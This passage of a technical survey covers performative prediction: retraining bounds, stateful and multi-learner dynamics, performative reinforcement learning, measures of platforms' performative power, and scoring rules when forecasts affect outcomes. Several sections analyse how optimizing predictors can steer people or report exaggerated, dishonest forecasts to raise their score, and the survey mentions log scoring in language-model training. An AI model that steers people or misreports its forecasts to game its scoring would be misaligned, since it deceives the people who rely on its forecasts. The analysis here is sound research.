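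In the worst case, people in the sample behave as the model forecasts, but the wider population does the opposite. For example, the model could look better with each retraining because drivers in San Francisco behave as the service predicts, then fail when drivers elsewhere don't. Rodemann and colleagues bound how much worse the model can do on the population than on the sample. The bound grows with m/n, the share of the sample whose data changed in response to the forecasts. They describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

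One study uses German employment records to illustrate bounds on how much worse a retrained model performs on new people than on its sample. Job centres may use forecasts of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and effective training makes the forecasts less accurate. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (about 3%) had at least one changed feature two weeks later. The bound says, with 95% confidence, that the model's average loss on new people exceeds its loss on the sample by at most 0.3. Sample size accounts for only 0.01 of this, and people's reaction to the forecasts accounts for the rest. A bound of 0.3 is loose, since a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would have a loss of only about 0.69. The researchers had no record of real forecasts, so they could not tell which of the 1,816 people had changed because of one.

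A second exercise simulated giving training to between 1% and 50% of 41,585 people, choosing those at highest predicted risk and assuming that training always led to a job. The guarantee weakened as more people got training. This shows that the bound rises, but not that the model's actual errors do, since a reaction that was easy to predict might do little harm.

One practical recommendation is to keep the first model, which was trained on data that no forecast had changed, and to use later samples only to estimate how many people react. Retraining improves that estimate but weakens the guarantee for the retrained model. The recommendation assumes that the original sample is a random draw from the population, so it does not apply to a sample made up only of drivers from one city.

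### How realistic is the distribution map?

Much of the theory assumes that people react directly to a model's parameters θ. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* quotes Izzo and colleagues' remark that this is unlikely "unless the population being modelled consists mostly of data scientists". Some later work therefore lets the data depend only on the model's predictions. Models of gaming similarly usually assume that people know the decision rule and respond to it optimally. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, calls full knowledge of the rule far from the truth. She also notes that some responses are real improvements. A pupil who studies harder to pass an admissions threshold becomes a better candidate, while one who changes schools to get a higher class rank may not.

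Nobody seems to have measured a distribution map in the real world. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* found no study that had, and explains why it would be difficult. Researchers would learn D(θ) only for the models they deployed, the results would apply only to that type of model, and the experiment could be expensive or unethical. Researchers instead invent the map, or add an invented reaction to real data, as in the credit simulation. Their experiments can show that a method works if people react in a certain way, but can't show that people actually react that way.

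The original theory's most doubtful assumption is that D(θ) stays fixed, so that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data distribution. Traffic may adjust to a new navigation service within hours, but loan applicants may take years to adapt to a new scoring rule. A bank that retrains every month would then be fitting its models to data from applicants who were still adapting. Earlier models may also have lasting effects, which requires a theory in which the data depend on past data as well as the current model.

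Even after people have finished adjusting to a model, their response may change as they learn how accurate its forecasts are. This is a bigger problem for optimal models than for stable ones. In the first coin example, the stable model's forecasts match what happens, so readers have no reason to change how they respond. The optimal model forecasts 83% for an event that happens 77% of the time, and anyone who keeps a record will notice. If its readers then halve their response, so that ε falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the same forecast has a loss of 0.206, compared with 0.1875 for the stable model, whose readers still respond as before.

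## Feedback that builds up over time and among several learners

A distribution map makes the data depend only on the model now in use. But a loan applicant who closed two credit lines to satisfy last year's scoring rule still has fewer credit lines when the bank adopts a new one. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore replace the distribution map with a transition map, Tr. It takes the previous data distribution and the current model, and gives the new distribution:

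d_t = Tr(d_(t−1); θ_t).

A distribution d has settled under a model θ if Tr(d; θ) = d, meaning that people have finished adjusting to that model. A stable pair is a model and a distribution that has settled under it, where no other model has a lower loss on that distribution. In a stable pair, neither the owner nor the people have a reason to change anything.

Brown and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable pair if the data depend weakly enough on both the past and the model. Suppose that changing the previous data or the model by some amount changes the new data by at most ε times that amount, and let β and γ measure the loss as they did in the one-step theory. The argument follows two histories:

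1. If their data differ by a and their models by b, their data differ by at most ε(a + b) one round later.
2. Retraining on those data gives models that differ by at most β/γ times as much.
3. The total difference therefore shrinks every round if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, so both histories approach the same stable pair.

Without memory, εβ/γ only had to be below 1. If β and γ are equal, memory halves the limit on ε, from 1 to 1/2. An example from the paper shows that the stricter limit is necessary. In a version with invented prices, a good costs $1 plus 60% of last month's price plus 60% of the forecast, and the forecaster always announces last month's price. The price rises from $1 to $2.20, $3.64 and $5.37, and never stops rising. If last month's price had no direct effect, the forecasts would settle at $2.50.

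### Retraining at once or waiting

One of the transition maps in the paper has people adapt by a fixed fraction each round. Take Simon's election, where a candidate would get 52% without a forecast and gains 0.4 points for every point above 50% in the published one, but suppose that her support now moves only halfway to its new level each week. The stable forecast is still 53.33%. A pollster who publishes the latest measured support can do so every week, or can wait three weeks for voters to react:

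| Week | Support with weekly updates | Support with updates every three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.00% | 52.00% |
| 1 | 52.40% | 52.40% |
| 2 | 52.68% | 52.60% |
| 3 | 52.88% | 52.70% |
| 6 | 53.18% | 53.03% |

Weekly updates get closer in the same time, but they take six forecasts instead of two. Brown and colleagues found the same trade-off in a version of the credit simulation where one group of applicants reacted to the current model, a second to the previous one and a third to the one before that. At every strength of reaction they tried, the model settled in fewer rounds when it was retrained every round, but it usually needed fewer retrainings when it was retrained every three rounds. Over the first ten rounds, the quickest group got about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest under either schedule, so waiting didn't remove the advantage of being well informed.

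Waiting too long between updates can also stop a process from converging. With the strong underdog effect, a pollster who let voters react fully before each update moved further from the correct 50.8% every time. If support moves halfway to its new level each week and he updates weekly, support goes from 52% to 50.5%, then 50.88%, then 50.78%. Slow reactions reduce the overshoot if he updates before they are complete.

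The best model in the long run may be a poor one to deploy today. In the first election, a pollster who publishes the stable 53.33% in the first week is 0.67 points too high, whereas 52.5% would have been exactly right. Brown and colleagues define the optimal model by its loss after people have settled, which ignores the losses before then. They also concede that an institution has no clear way to check that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure how sensitive it is.

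The state can also be the mix of groups in the population. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), each group's share of a model's users changes with the model's accuracy for that group. If people leave a service that predicts badly for them, their group supplies less of the next training data, and retraining may then make predictions even worse for the members who remain.

### Policies that change their own environment

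Some systems take a series of actions instead of making predictions. Reinforcement learning trains them in a Markov decision process, where each action earns a reward and moves the system between states with certain probabilities. The aim is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) consider policies whose deployment changes both the rewards and the transition probabilities. A self-driving car, for example, may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

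Deploying a policy π produces an environment M(π). The policy is performatively stable if no other policy would get more reward in M(π). It is performatively optimal if no other policy π′ would get more reward in M(π′) than π gets in M(π). Mandal and colleagues show the difference with one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy chooses a with probability θ, the reward is 1/2 − εθ for a and 1/2 + εθ for b. Always choosing b is stable and gives a reward of 1/2 per step. Choosing a with probability 1/4 gives an average of 1/2 + ε/8, because using a raises the reward for b. But b then has the higher reward, so retraining switches to b entirely and the extra reward disappears.

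Retraining can be erratic because the total reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. A tiny change in rewards can then switch the best policy from one action to another, as happened with the loss βyθ in the one-step theory. Mandal and colleagues add a regularisation term, which penalises policies for concentrating on a few actions and states:

maximise Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)².

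Here d(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the reward. The penalty makes the objective curved, so the best policy moves gradually as the environment changes. If λ is large enough, repeated retraining converges to a policy that is stable for the penalised objective and approximately stable for the original one.

The guarantee requires a very large λ, about 2 million for ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01 for both rewards and transitions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so rewards would have almost no effect on the policy.

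Their experiments suggest that much less regularisation can be enough. An agent steered an actor across a grid, and simulated followers could vote to override its moves. With the regularisation strength λ set to 1, retraining converged when the followers responded smoothly to the agent's policy, but failed when small changes in the policy could reverse their decisions. When the smoothness of the responses was held fixed, retraining converged only if λ was large enough, and larger values made it converge faster. When the agent had to learn from sampled journeys, more samples brought it closer to the stable policy. As in the credit simulation, the researchers chose how the followers would react.

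### Extensions from 2024 to 2026

*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) studies settings where rewards and transitions depend on both the current policy and their own previous values. It proposes keeping a policy for several rounds, then retraining on data from all of them, with more weight on recent rounds. In a similar grid experiment, this method settled faster than retraining every round or retraining only on the last round's data, whether the second agent moved 15% or 50% of the way to its new response each round. The experiment measured each policy's distance from the final policy of the same run, so it shows how quickly each method settled more clearly than how good the resulting policies were.

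*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the convergence results to larger problems in which a limited set of features describes the states and actions. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for the optimal policy instead of a stable one. According to Mandal's *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods that aim for the optimal policy need additional regularity conditions.

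Mandal also shows that mixing policies at random doesn't remove the need for a smooth response, although Farina and Perdomo showed that mixing models does so for predictions. In a simplified version of his counterexample, a run succeeds only if the policy presses the safe one of two buttons twice in a row, and the safe button is always the one with which the deployed policy succeeds less often. A nearly random policy succeeds about a quarter of the time. If the owner alternates between nearly random policies that lean slightly towards each button, each button is safe half the time, so a policy that always pressed the same button would succeed half the time.

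A policy that always pressed the left button would succeed half the time in those same environments, so the mixture isn't stable. But changing only one of the two presses would gain nothing. Mandal calls such a mixture locally stable, and proves that learners can reach local stability in any environment, however abruptly it responds. In the button example, no mixture is stable against a complete change of policy. He shows that this stronger stability is approximately achievable if deployment can change the transition probabilities only slightly, whether smoothly or in jumps.

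### Several learners

Drivers use several navigation apps, and students apply to several universities, so the data one institution sees depend on other institutions' models. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) defines two kinds of equilibrium for this situation. In a performatively stable equilibrium, each institution's model has the lowest possible loss on the data that all the models together produce. In a Nash equilibrium, no institution could lower its loss by changing its model while the others keep theirs, taking into account how the change would affect the data.

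Suppose two forecasters of the biased coin each have half the influence of the original one, so that ε is 0.1 for each. In the stable equilibrium, both forecast heads at 75%, the same as a single forecaster's stable forecast. In the Nash equilibrium, both forecast 78.6%, below the single forecaster's optimal forecast of 83.3%. Each exaggerates less because its own forecast has less effect on the coin's bias.

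If retraining converges, it converges to a stable equilibrium. For each learner, let ρ be the same product of sensitivity and loss as in the one-step theory, but with sensitivity measured against changes in everyone's models. Narang and colleagues prove that if the squares of the learners' ρ values add up to less than 1, there is a single stable equilibrium and retraining converges to it. Nash equilibria are harder to find, and the known methods need more restrictive conditions. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) notes that existing analyses of stable equilibria all assume that the data respond smoothly to changes in the models.

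Learners that would each converge alone can cycle when they learn together. In the earlier example, a trip takes 42 minutes in the rain, less half a minute for every minute by which the forecast exceeds 30. One app that keeps announcing the latest travel time converges to 38 minutes. If there are two apps, each with that same effect, and both forecast 42 minutes, the trip takes 30. If both then forecast 30, it takes 42, and they alternate forever, although a forecast of 36 from both would be correct. The squares of their ρ values add up to exactly 1. With three such apps, each swing would be 1.5 times as large as the last. If the two apps moved their forecasts only halfway to the latest travel time, both would reach 36 after one round. If they instead split the drivers that one app used to have, their combined effect would be no larger than that one app's.

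The dynamics can also become chaotic, which means that forecasts never settle into a pattern and tiny initial differences grow large. Mandal notes that this often happens when several agents keep adopting their best response to one another. In an invented example, n services forecast whether a nightclub will be full. Higher forecasts attract people up to a point and then deter them, so that if all the services announce p, the probability that the club fills is np(1 − p). With two services, retraining settles at 50%. With four, a first forecast of 30% leads to 4% after ten rounds, while a first forecast of 30.1% leads to 62%. A forecast of 75% from all four would be correct, but retraining doesn't reach it.

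Mixing also works with several learners. Farina and Perdomo prove that if every learner uses a no-regret method, choosing at random among the rounds played gives a stable outcome. All the learners must use their models from the same round, so competitors would need to share the random choice. For policies, Mandal shows that similar methods reach local stability but can fail to reach the stronger kind, even in a fixed game that doesn't respond to the policies.

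### Recasting the problem as ordinary reinforcement learning

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that performative prediction with memory can be modeled as a Markov decision process. The state is the current data distribution, the action is the model that the owner deploys, and the reward is higher when the loss is lower. The owner could therefore solve the problem with reinforcement learning, but this has two drawbacks.

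One drawback of ordinary reinforcement learning is that, like a standard bandit method, it doesn't use the data to judge models it hasn't deployed. The survey therefore concludes that specialised methods can be more efficient. Brown and colleagues add that a reinforcement learner has to explore, which here means trying out models on people to learn their effects, while retraining never does.

The other cost is the distinction between predicting people and steering them. In reinforcement learning, moving to a better state is part of the task, and here a better state can be a population that is easier to predict. Suppose that in the original coin example, with ε = 0.2, the coin moves only a quarter of the way to its new bias each round. The forecast of heads then depends on which effects the forecaster counts:

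| Effects counted | Forecast after settling |
|---|---|
| None (repeated retraining) | 75% |
| This round's | 76.7% |
| Those in all future rounds, equally | 83.3% |

The more of the future she counts, the more she exaggerates. The same concern arises with training that rewards influence.

Performative reinforcement learning keeps part of the distinction. A stable policy is optimized to reach good states while taking the rules of its environment as given, including the ways people have adapted to it. The designer decides which effects count as changes in the state and which as changes in the rules. If a recommendation system's designer treats users' habits as part of the rules, a stable policy has no incentive to change them, although it may still do so by accident. The policy can earn reward by changing those habits if the designer treats them as part of the state.

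## Performative power: how far a predictor can steer people

How strongly a forecast affects events depends on how many people it reaches and whether they have other forecasts to consult. Morgenstern already knew this in 1928, when he distinguished a forecaster with a monopoly from several who compete. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned the idea into a number that an investigator can estimate. A firm's performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that it could cause by changing its predictions:

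P = max over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here U is a group of people, and the sum runs over its members. For each person u, z(u) is what they do now, and z_f(u) is what they would do if the firm switched to predictor f. F is the set of predictors the firm could switch to, dist measures how different the two behaviours are, and E averages over chance.

Suppose 1,000 drivers use a navigation app, and let z be 1 for a driver who takes the bridge and 0 for one who takes the tunnel. If the app's owner added five minutes to the forecast for the bridge, 100 drivers would switch to the tunnel. If he added ten, 240 would switch to the tunnel and 10 others to the emptier bridge. The average changes in z are 0.1 and 0.25, so if these are his only options, his performative power is the larger value, 0.25. Switches in opposite directions don't cancel out, because the owner caused both.

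An investigator can apply the formula to different groups. On a video site, U could be the viewers, with z as the hours they spend watching a genre, or the creators, with z describing the videos they make.

### Learning and steering

A firm can make its predictions more accurate by learning what people do, or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. For example, a video site could promote channels that post the same kind of video every week, because their popularity is easier to forecast. Firms can also steer people for profit, such as by recommending addictive videos.

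Hardt and colleagues separate learning from steering by splitting a model's performative risk into two parts. Write R(φ, θ) for the loss of model θ on the data that an earlier model φ produced. Then

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

Ordinary training lowers the first part, while the part in brackets is the change in loss due to θ's own effect on the data. Let θ_SL be the model that ordinary training produces, θ_PO the performatively optimal model, and L the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. Power limits what the firm can gain by steering:

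PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP.

The proof takes three steps:

1. No model can move the data by more than P from where they are now, so the data from any two models differ by at most 2P.
2. A model's loss on its own data therefore differs from its loss on φ's data by at most 2LP.
3. On φ's data, θ_SL does at least as well as θ_PO. Moving each model from φ's data to its own changes its loss by at most 2LP, so θ_PO can be ahead by at most 4LP.

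The bound is most useful when power is close to zero, since the firm then has almost nothing to gain by steering. Otherwise it can be very loose. For example, the biased coin has a stable forecast of 75% heads and an optimal forecast of 83.3%. If the forecaster can announce anything from 50% to 100%, the chance of heads stays between 70% and 80%. Her power is 0.05, because at most 5% of tosses would come out differently, and L is 1. The bound on her gain from steering is therefore 0.2, but she gains only about 0.004.

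A predictor with large performative power may not be able to use it to improve its accuracy. For example, the service that forecasts travel times in the rain can lengthen or shorten trips, but its stable forecast is already optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a firm without performative power to a price taker in economics, which has to accept the market price, and a firm with performative power to a price maker.

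### One dominant firm

Hardt and colleagues study where performative power comes from using a model in which people change their data to get a favourable decision. Suppose a loan is worth $100 to every applicant and the best alternative is worth $60, so an applicant will spend up to $40 to qualify. Suppose also that raising her credit score costs $1 a point and doesn't make her more likely to repay.

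The bank wants to lend to people whose original score is at least 600, since they are more likely than not to repay. If it sets the cut-off at 600, everyone who started at 560 or more will reach it. If it sets the cut-off at 640, only people who started at 600 or more can afford to reach it, so the bank lends to exactly those people. But applicants who started between 600 and 639 now have to pay to raise their scores for a loan they already deserved, and those who started at 600 spend their whole $40. If there were no alternative to the loan, the bank would set the cut-off at 700, and applicants who started at 600 would spend the full $100.

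In this model, a firm's power is at most twice the surplus times the distance that a dollar of spending can move someone's data. Here the surplus is $40 and a dollar can move a score by one point, so the limit is 80 points. The factor of two reflects that gaming can raise or lower a score by up to 40 points. If the alternative is as good as the loan, nobody spends anything and the bank has no power.

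A predictor has more power when it can personalise its decisions. With a single cut-off of 640, applicants who start at 500 or 700 spend nothing, because the first won't try to reach it and the second already has. If the bank could instead set each applicant's cut-off 40 points above their original score, it could make everyone spend $40.

### Competing firms

Competition reduces each firm's power. In the biased coin example, the equilibrium forecast falls from 78.6% with two equally influential forecasters to 75.6% with ten. Hardt and colleagues prove that as the number of such firms grows, their equilibrium approaches a performatively stable model. If the firms collude, perhaps because the same investors own large stakes in all of them, their power adds up and they can return to the optimal forecast of 83.3%. Competition doesn't always make predictions more accurate, since the stable model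 can have the highest performative risk of any model.

When firms offer identical services and people always choose the better deal, two firms can be enough to eliminate each one's performative power. Suppose two banks compete for the same loan applicants, and neither will accept a cut-off at which it loses money. If both set their cut-offs higher than necessary, either could attract all the applicants by lowering its own slightly, so both end up at the lowest cut-off that avoids a loss. If one bank then raised its cut-off, its applicants would go to the other bank and behave as before. Since neither bank can change what applicants do, each has zero performative power. This resembles Joseph Bertrand's result in economics that two sellers of identical goods will undercut each other until neither makes a profit.

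Applicants may still spend money to reach the cut-off, so the banks together affect their behaviour even though neither has any power alone. Real services also differ, and a driver who is used to one navigation app may keep it even if another is slightly better.

The people whose data train a model can also steer it if they act together. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a strategy in which a group adds a rare signal, such as a hidden watermark, to its members' data and pairs it with the label that the group wants the model to learn. If the group makes up a share α of the population, and a share ξ of ordinary data would contain the signal anyway, the strategy succeeds with probability at least

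1 − ξ(1 − α)/α.

With α at 1% and ξ at 0.1%, that is about 90%. If a platform promotes the videos it predicts will be popular, and promotion adds $50 to a video's revenue, members gain at least $45 each on average. The stronger the effect of the platform's predictions, the more such a group gains by influencing them.

### Measuring a search engine's power

Performative power is the maximum effect over all possible changes to the predictor, so the measured effect of any one change gives a lower bound. Hardt and colleagues use this to reinterpret a study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. In that study, showing an advert in the first slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per display, or 21% of the second slot's usual rate. Treating this increase as a lower bound on performative power requires assuming that what one user sees doesn't affect what another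 clicks.

In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Part of the dispute was how many clicks Google could redirect by rearranging results. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) found a way to measure that effect without any control over Google's algorithm.

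They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension called Powermeter. Whenever a participant searched on Google, the extension picked at random between leaving the page alone and making one of six changes, such as swapping the first two results or hiding the adverts. It did this in about 40 milliseconds, before the page appeared. On Bing, it only ever swapped the first two results. Between September 2023 and January 2024 the researchers collected 56,971 clicks. They kept 45,625 of these, partly because they discarded each participant's first four days, when people might have been conscious of the study. The effects on Google were large:

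| Change | Loss of clicks for the result moved down |
|---|---|
| First result moved down one place | 44% (from 43% of all clicks to 24%) |
| First result moved down two places | More than half |
| Second result moved down one place | 39% |
| First result moved down one place, and a shopping box added | 53% |
| First result moved down one place, and adverts and a shopping box added | 66% |

The last two figures are less certain than the others because they come from searches where Google normally shows a shopping box, which were only 3.2% of the total. If each search is a unit and z is 1 when the user clicks the usual top result, moving that result down two places changes the average of z by 0.27, so Google's performative power in this sense is at least 0.27.

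In every order that the researchers tried, the top result got the most clicks, so each order was close to performatively stable. If a search engine used clicks to check its ranking, they would confirm almost any of these orders. But the usual top result got more clicks in first place than other results did when they were moved there, which suggests that Google's ranking also reflects relevance.

The participants were people the researchers contacted personally, so they may not be typical. The Commission's decision reported a similar effect in the United Kingdom when a result moved down two places, which makes the Google estimate more credible. The effect on Bing seemed even larger, but that estimate is based on only about 600 searches.

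The experiment also measures immediate reactions, because the page changed at random from one search to the next. If Google always put a good result third, users might learn to look further down, or leave. An earlier experiment on Bing, which was part of the Commission's investigation, had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

Researchers can sometimes estimate a predictor's influence from existing records by including past predictions as an extra input when they model the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that this can work if the predictions were suitably randomised or took only a few values. When there are only a few values, two nearly identical applicants on either side of a cut-off get different predictions, and a difference in their outcomes shows the prediction's effect. If similar people always get similar predictions, researchers may not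 be able to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the person's circumstances.

### What the number leaves out

An estimate of performative power means little unless the investigator states whose behaviour it covers, which changes the firm could make, and how long people had to react. Allowing the firm more changes can raise the estimate but cannot lower it. Estimates in different units, such as clicks and credit-score points, are not comparable.

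The definition also assumes that people respond to the predictor the firm actually deploys. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) studies firms that disclose one model and deploy another. To apply the definition to such a firm, an investigator would have to count its announcements among the changes it could make.

Hardt and colleagues treat high performative power as a sign of potential harm that deserves further investigation, since a firm can also use that power to help people. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a marketplace and measures consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay. Compared with a ranking by quality, the surplus fell by 27% when the platform learned its own ranking and by 37% when sellers also learned to manipulate the results. It rose by about 10% when only the sellers learned to manipulate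 the results, because those who manipulated more also tended to have better products. The simulation shows that steering can hurt buyers, but not how much it hurts them in any real marketplace.

Performative power is an average, so it can miss the influence of a forecaster who has few readers if one of them is important. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 subscribers, including the finance minister. If the analyst forecasts that a certain bank will probably collapse, the minister will rescue it, which cuts the chance of collapse from 60% to 10%. The other 999 subscribers do nothing. If U is the set of subscribers and z records whether each of them acts, the analyst's power is 0.001. If U contains only the bank and z records whether it collapses, the analyst's power is 0.5.

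The larger figure is the relevant one for what she could gain by steering, because she is scored on whether the bank collapses. The formula allows either choice, so an investigator who counts readers will overlook her influence unless he already knows about the minister. Counting readers can also lead him to overestimate a forecaster's influence over the outcome. An eclipse forecast can send millions of people outdoors, which gives the forecaster a lot of power over their behaviour but none over the eclipse. Hardt and colleagues mention that the definition could be extended to capture uneven effects, but they don't develop this.

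### Use in competition cases

Competition authorities often rely on market shares, which say little about digital platforms when accounts are free and many users are inactive. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show how an authority could use their measurements instead, with a hypothetical price-comparison site:

1. Google supplies 80% of the site's visitors. (The Commission reported figures of up to 82% for such sites.)
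2. The site is among the top two results for 70% of those visits.
3. Google can take away 66% of its clicks when it is first and, by assumption, a fifth less when it is second. Using the lower figure for both gives about 53%.
4. Google can therefore redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's visitors.

The 30% is only as reliable as the 66%, which comes from a small part of the data.

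Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest that the same approach would suit the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint against Amazon, which alleges that the company steers shoppers away from offers outside its "Buy Box". Mendler-Dünner and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how to fit performative power into existing law. The G7's *2025 compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* lists laws in the European Union, Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan that set specific rules for digital platforms. Regulators could use experiments like Powermeter to check whether a remedy had reduced a platform's ability to redirect its users.

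### Ranking predictors by strength and impact

Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, offer a rougher tool for organisations that can't run such experiments. They rate a model's performative strength by how much its use changes the data it later learns from or faces, and its performative impact by how serious the consequences of that change are. Their examples cover all nine combinations:

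| Strength | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Earthquake aftershocks | Demand for a shop's stock | One-time exploitation of a market |
| Medium | Music recommendations | Online shopping recommendations | Risk scores for bail decisions |
| High | Characters in a video game | Surge pricing for taxis | Credit scoring |

They recommend ordinary monitoring when strength is low and impact is low or medium, and automated retraining when impact is low but strength is medium or high. When impact is high, they advise against automated retraining and want people to redesign the model and oversee its use. They don't describe what to do when impact is medium and strength is medium or high, which is where online shopping and surge pricing fall.

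Impact here means only the consequences of the prediction's influence. A hurricane forecast can save many lives, but Fybish and Susnjak rate its performative impact as negligible because it doesn't change the hurricane. They apply this rule inconsistently, giving a shop's demand forecast medium impact because errors lead to wasted stock or lost sales. Those losses come from the forecast's inaccuracy, not from its influence on demand.

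Fybish and Susnjak rate the bail model's strength as only medium because a judge makes the final decision. Like the finance minister, the judge is one powerful reader, and the score affects the defendant only through that reader. If the judge nearly always follows the score, its influence is about as strong as if the decision were automatic. Fybish and Susnjak concede that their ratings are subjective and that practical tools for making them have yet to be developed. Measuring how often judges change their decisions when the score changes would give this rating a firmer basis.

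## Honest reporting when the forecast affects the outcome

Performative power limits how much a forecaster could gain by steering events. Whether she has any reason to steer them depends on the scoring rule, which gives her a score based on her forecast and the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if announcing the probabilities she believes maximises her expected score, and strictly proper if every other announcement gives a lower expected score.

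The quadratic rule, also called the Brier score, subtracts the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic rule gives her the logarithm of the probability she assigned to whatever happened. Developers of large language models use this rule in training. If she announces p and the event's true probability is q, her expected scores are:

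- quadratic: −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)
- logarithmic: q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

If her forecast can't affect q, she can't change the second part of the quadratic score, and the first part is highest when p = q. The expected logarithmic score has slope q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q. Both rules are therefore strictly proper. A rule that pays her p if the event happens and 1 − p if it doesn't is not proper. If she thinks the event is 70% likely, her expected payment is 0.3 + 0.4p, so she does best by announcing 100%.

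The theory of proper scoring rules has always depended on the forecast having no effect on the outcome. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts a history in which McCarthy's 1956 characterisation of these rules is an early landmark. Boeken and colleagues quote McCarthy as assuming that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays her can influence the event.

### Why a more certain event pays better

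All strictly proper rules have the same structure, which Gneiting and Raftery's work established in general. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the expected score can be written as

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

G(p) is the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is p, and g is the slope of G. The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere. The right-hand side is the height at q of the line tangent to G at p. This line lies below a strictly convex curve except where they touch, so when the true probability is q, announcing anything else gives a lower expected score than G(q).

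Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster's expected score G(p) is −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 when the event has a 50% chance, −0.09 when it has a 90% chance, and 0 when it is certain to happen or certain not to. Strictly proper rules that treat the two outcomes alike all give higher expected scores when the probabilities are more extreme. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) states this for all strictly proper rules, but it can fail when a rule treats the outcomes differently. For example, a version of the quadratic rule that adds 1 to the score whenever the event happens is still strictly proper, because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast. But G(p) is then p², so the expected score is highest when the event is certain to happen and lowest when it is certain not to.

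No strictly proper scoring rule can make an honest forecaster indifferent to how likely the event is, because her expected score G would have to be constant, and strict propriety requires G to be strictly convex. This is harmless when she forecasts eclipses, but it matters when her announcement can change the event's probability.

### The best-scoring forecast is rarely honest

If announcing p gives the event a probability of f(p), her expected score is G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p). She can now raise it by being accurate or by moving the event towards a probability that pays better. Unless her best forecast is 0% or 100%, the slope of this score must be zero there, which gives

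p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

The left-hand side is the error in her forecast. On the right-hand side, f′(p) is how many points the event's probability moves for each point added to the forecast, and g′(p) measures how sharply G curves. With the quadratic rule, the error is f′(p) × (p − 0.5), so it grows with her influence and with the distance of her forecast from 50%. This is why the optimal forecaster of the biased coin exaggerated.

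Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a dishonest forecast can score higher than the honest one, even if there is only one honest forecast and changing the forecast by a percentage point changes the probability of the outcome by less than a point. They show that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any honest forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, some such relationship between forecast and outcome has this effect.

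If every forecast came true, so that f(p) = p, some forecast would score higher than a forecast of 60%, because G isn't flat. Weakening the influence very slightly can make 60% the only honest forecast, and if the change is small enough, the other forecast still scores higher. For example, with f(p) = 0.6 + 0.9(p − 0.6) and the quadratic rule, announcing 60% gives an expected squared error of 0.24. Announcing 100% makes the event 96% likely and gives an expected squared error of 0.04.

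Such cases are typical. Oesterheld and colleagues draw the response at random from a broad family of smooth curves and prove that, with probability 1, no honest forecast strictly between 0% and 100% has the best score. By the formula above, an honest forecast can be best only if the forecast's influence is zero at that exact point, or if G is at its lowest there, as it is at 50% under the quadratic rule. A random curve has zero probability of meeting either condition. The theorem doesn't cover events that forecasts don't affect, for which honesty is still best. It also doesn't show how large the errors are, which can range from trivial to enormous.

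### How far the error can go

Let L be the most that the outcome can move per point of forecast. Under the quadratic rule, the error in the best-scoring forecast of a yes-or-no event is at most L/2. Under the logarithmic rule it is at most about 0.22L. To see the difference, take a response with L = 0.25 and a single honest forecast of 83.3%:

| | Best forecast | Resulting probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
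| Quadratic rule | 100% | 87.5% | 12.5 points |
| Logarithmic rule | about 90% | about 85% | about 5 points |

The quadratic rule can reward a forecaster for calling an event certain when it fails to happen one time in eight. The logarithmic rule never does, because its penalty for calling something certain and being wrong is infinite.

Oesterheld and colleagues also bound how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the honest one. If L is below 1, this distance is at most the bound on the forecast's error, divided by 1 − L. The distance is larger than the error because the outcome moves part of the way with the forecast. In the table, the quadratic forecaster is 12.5 points from the truth and 16.7 points from the honest forecast, which is the largest distance the bound allows. They show that no useful bound of this kind exists if L is 1 or more.

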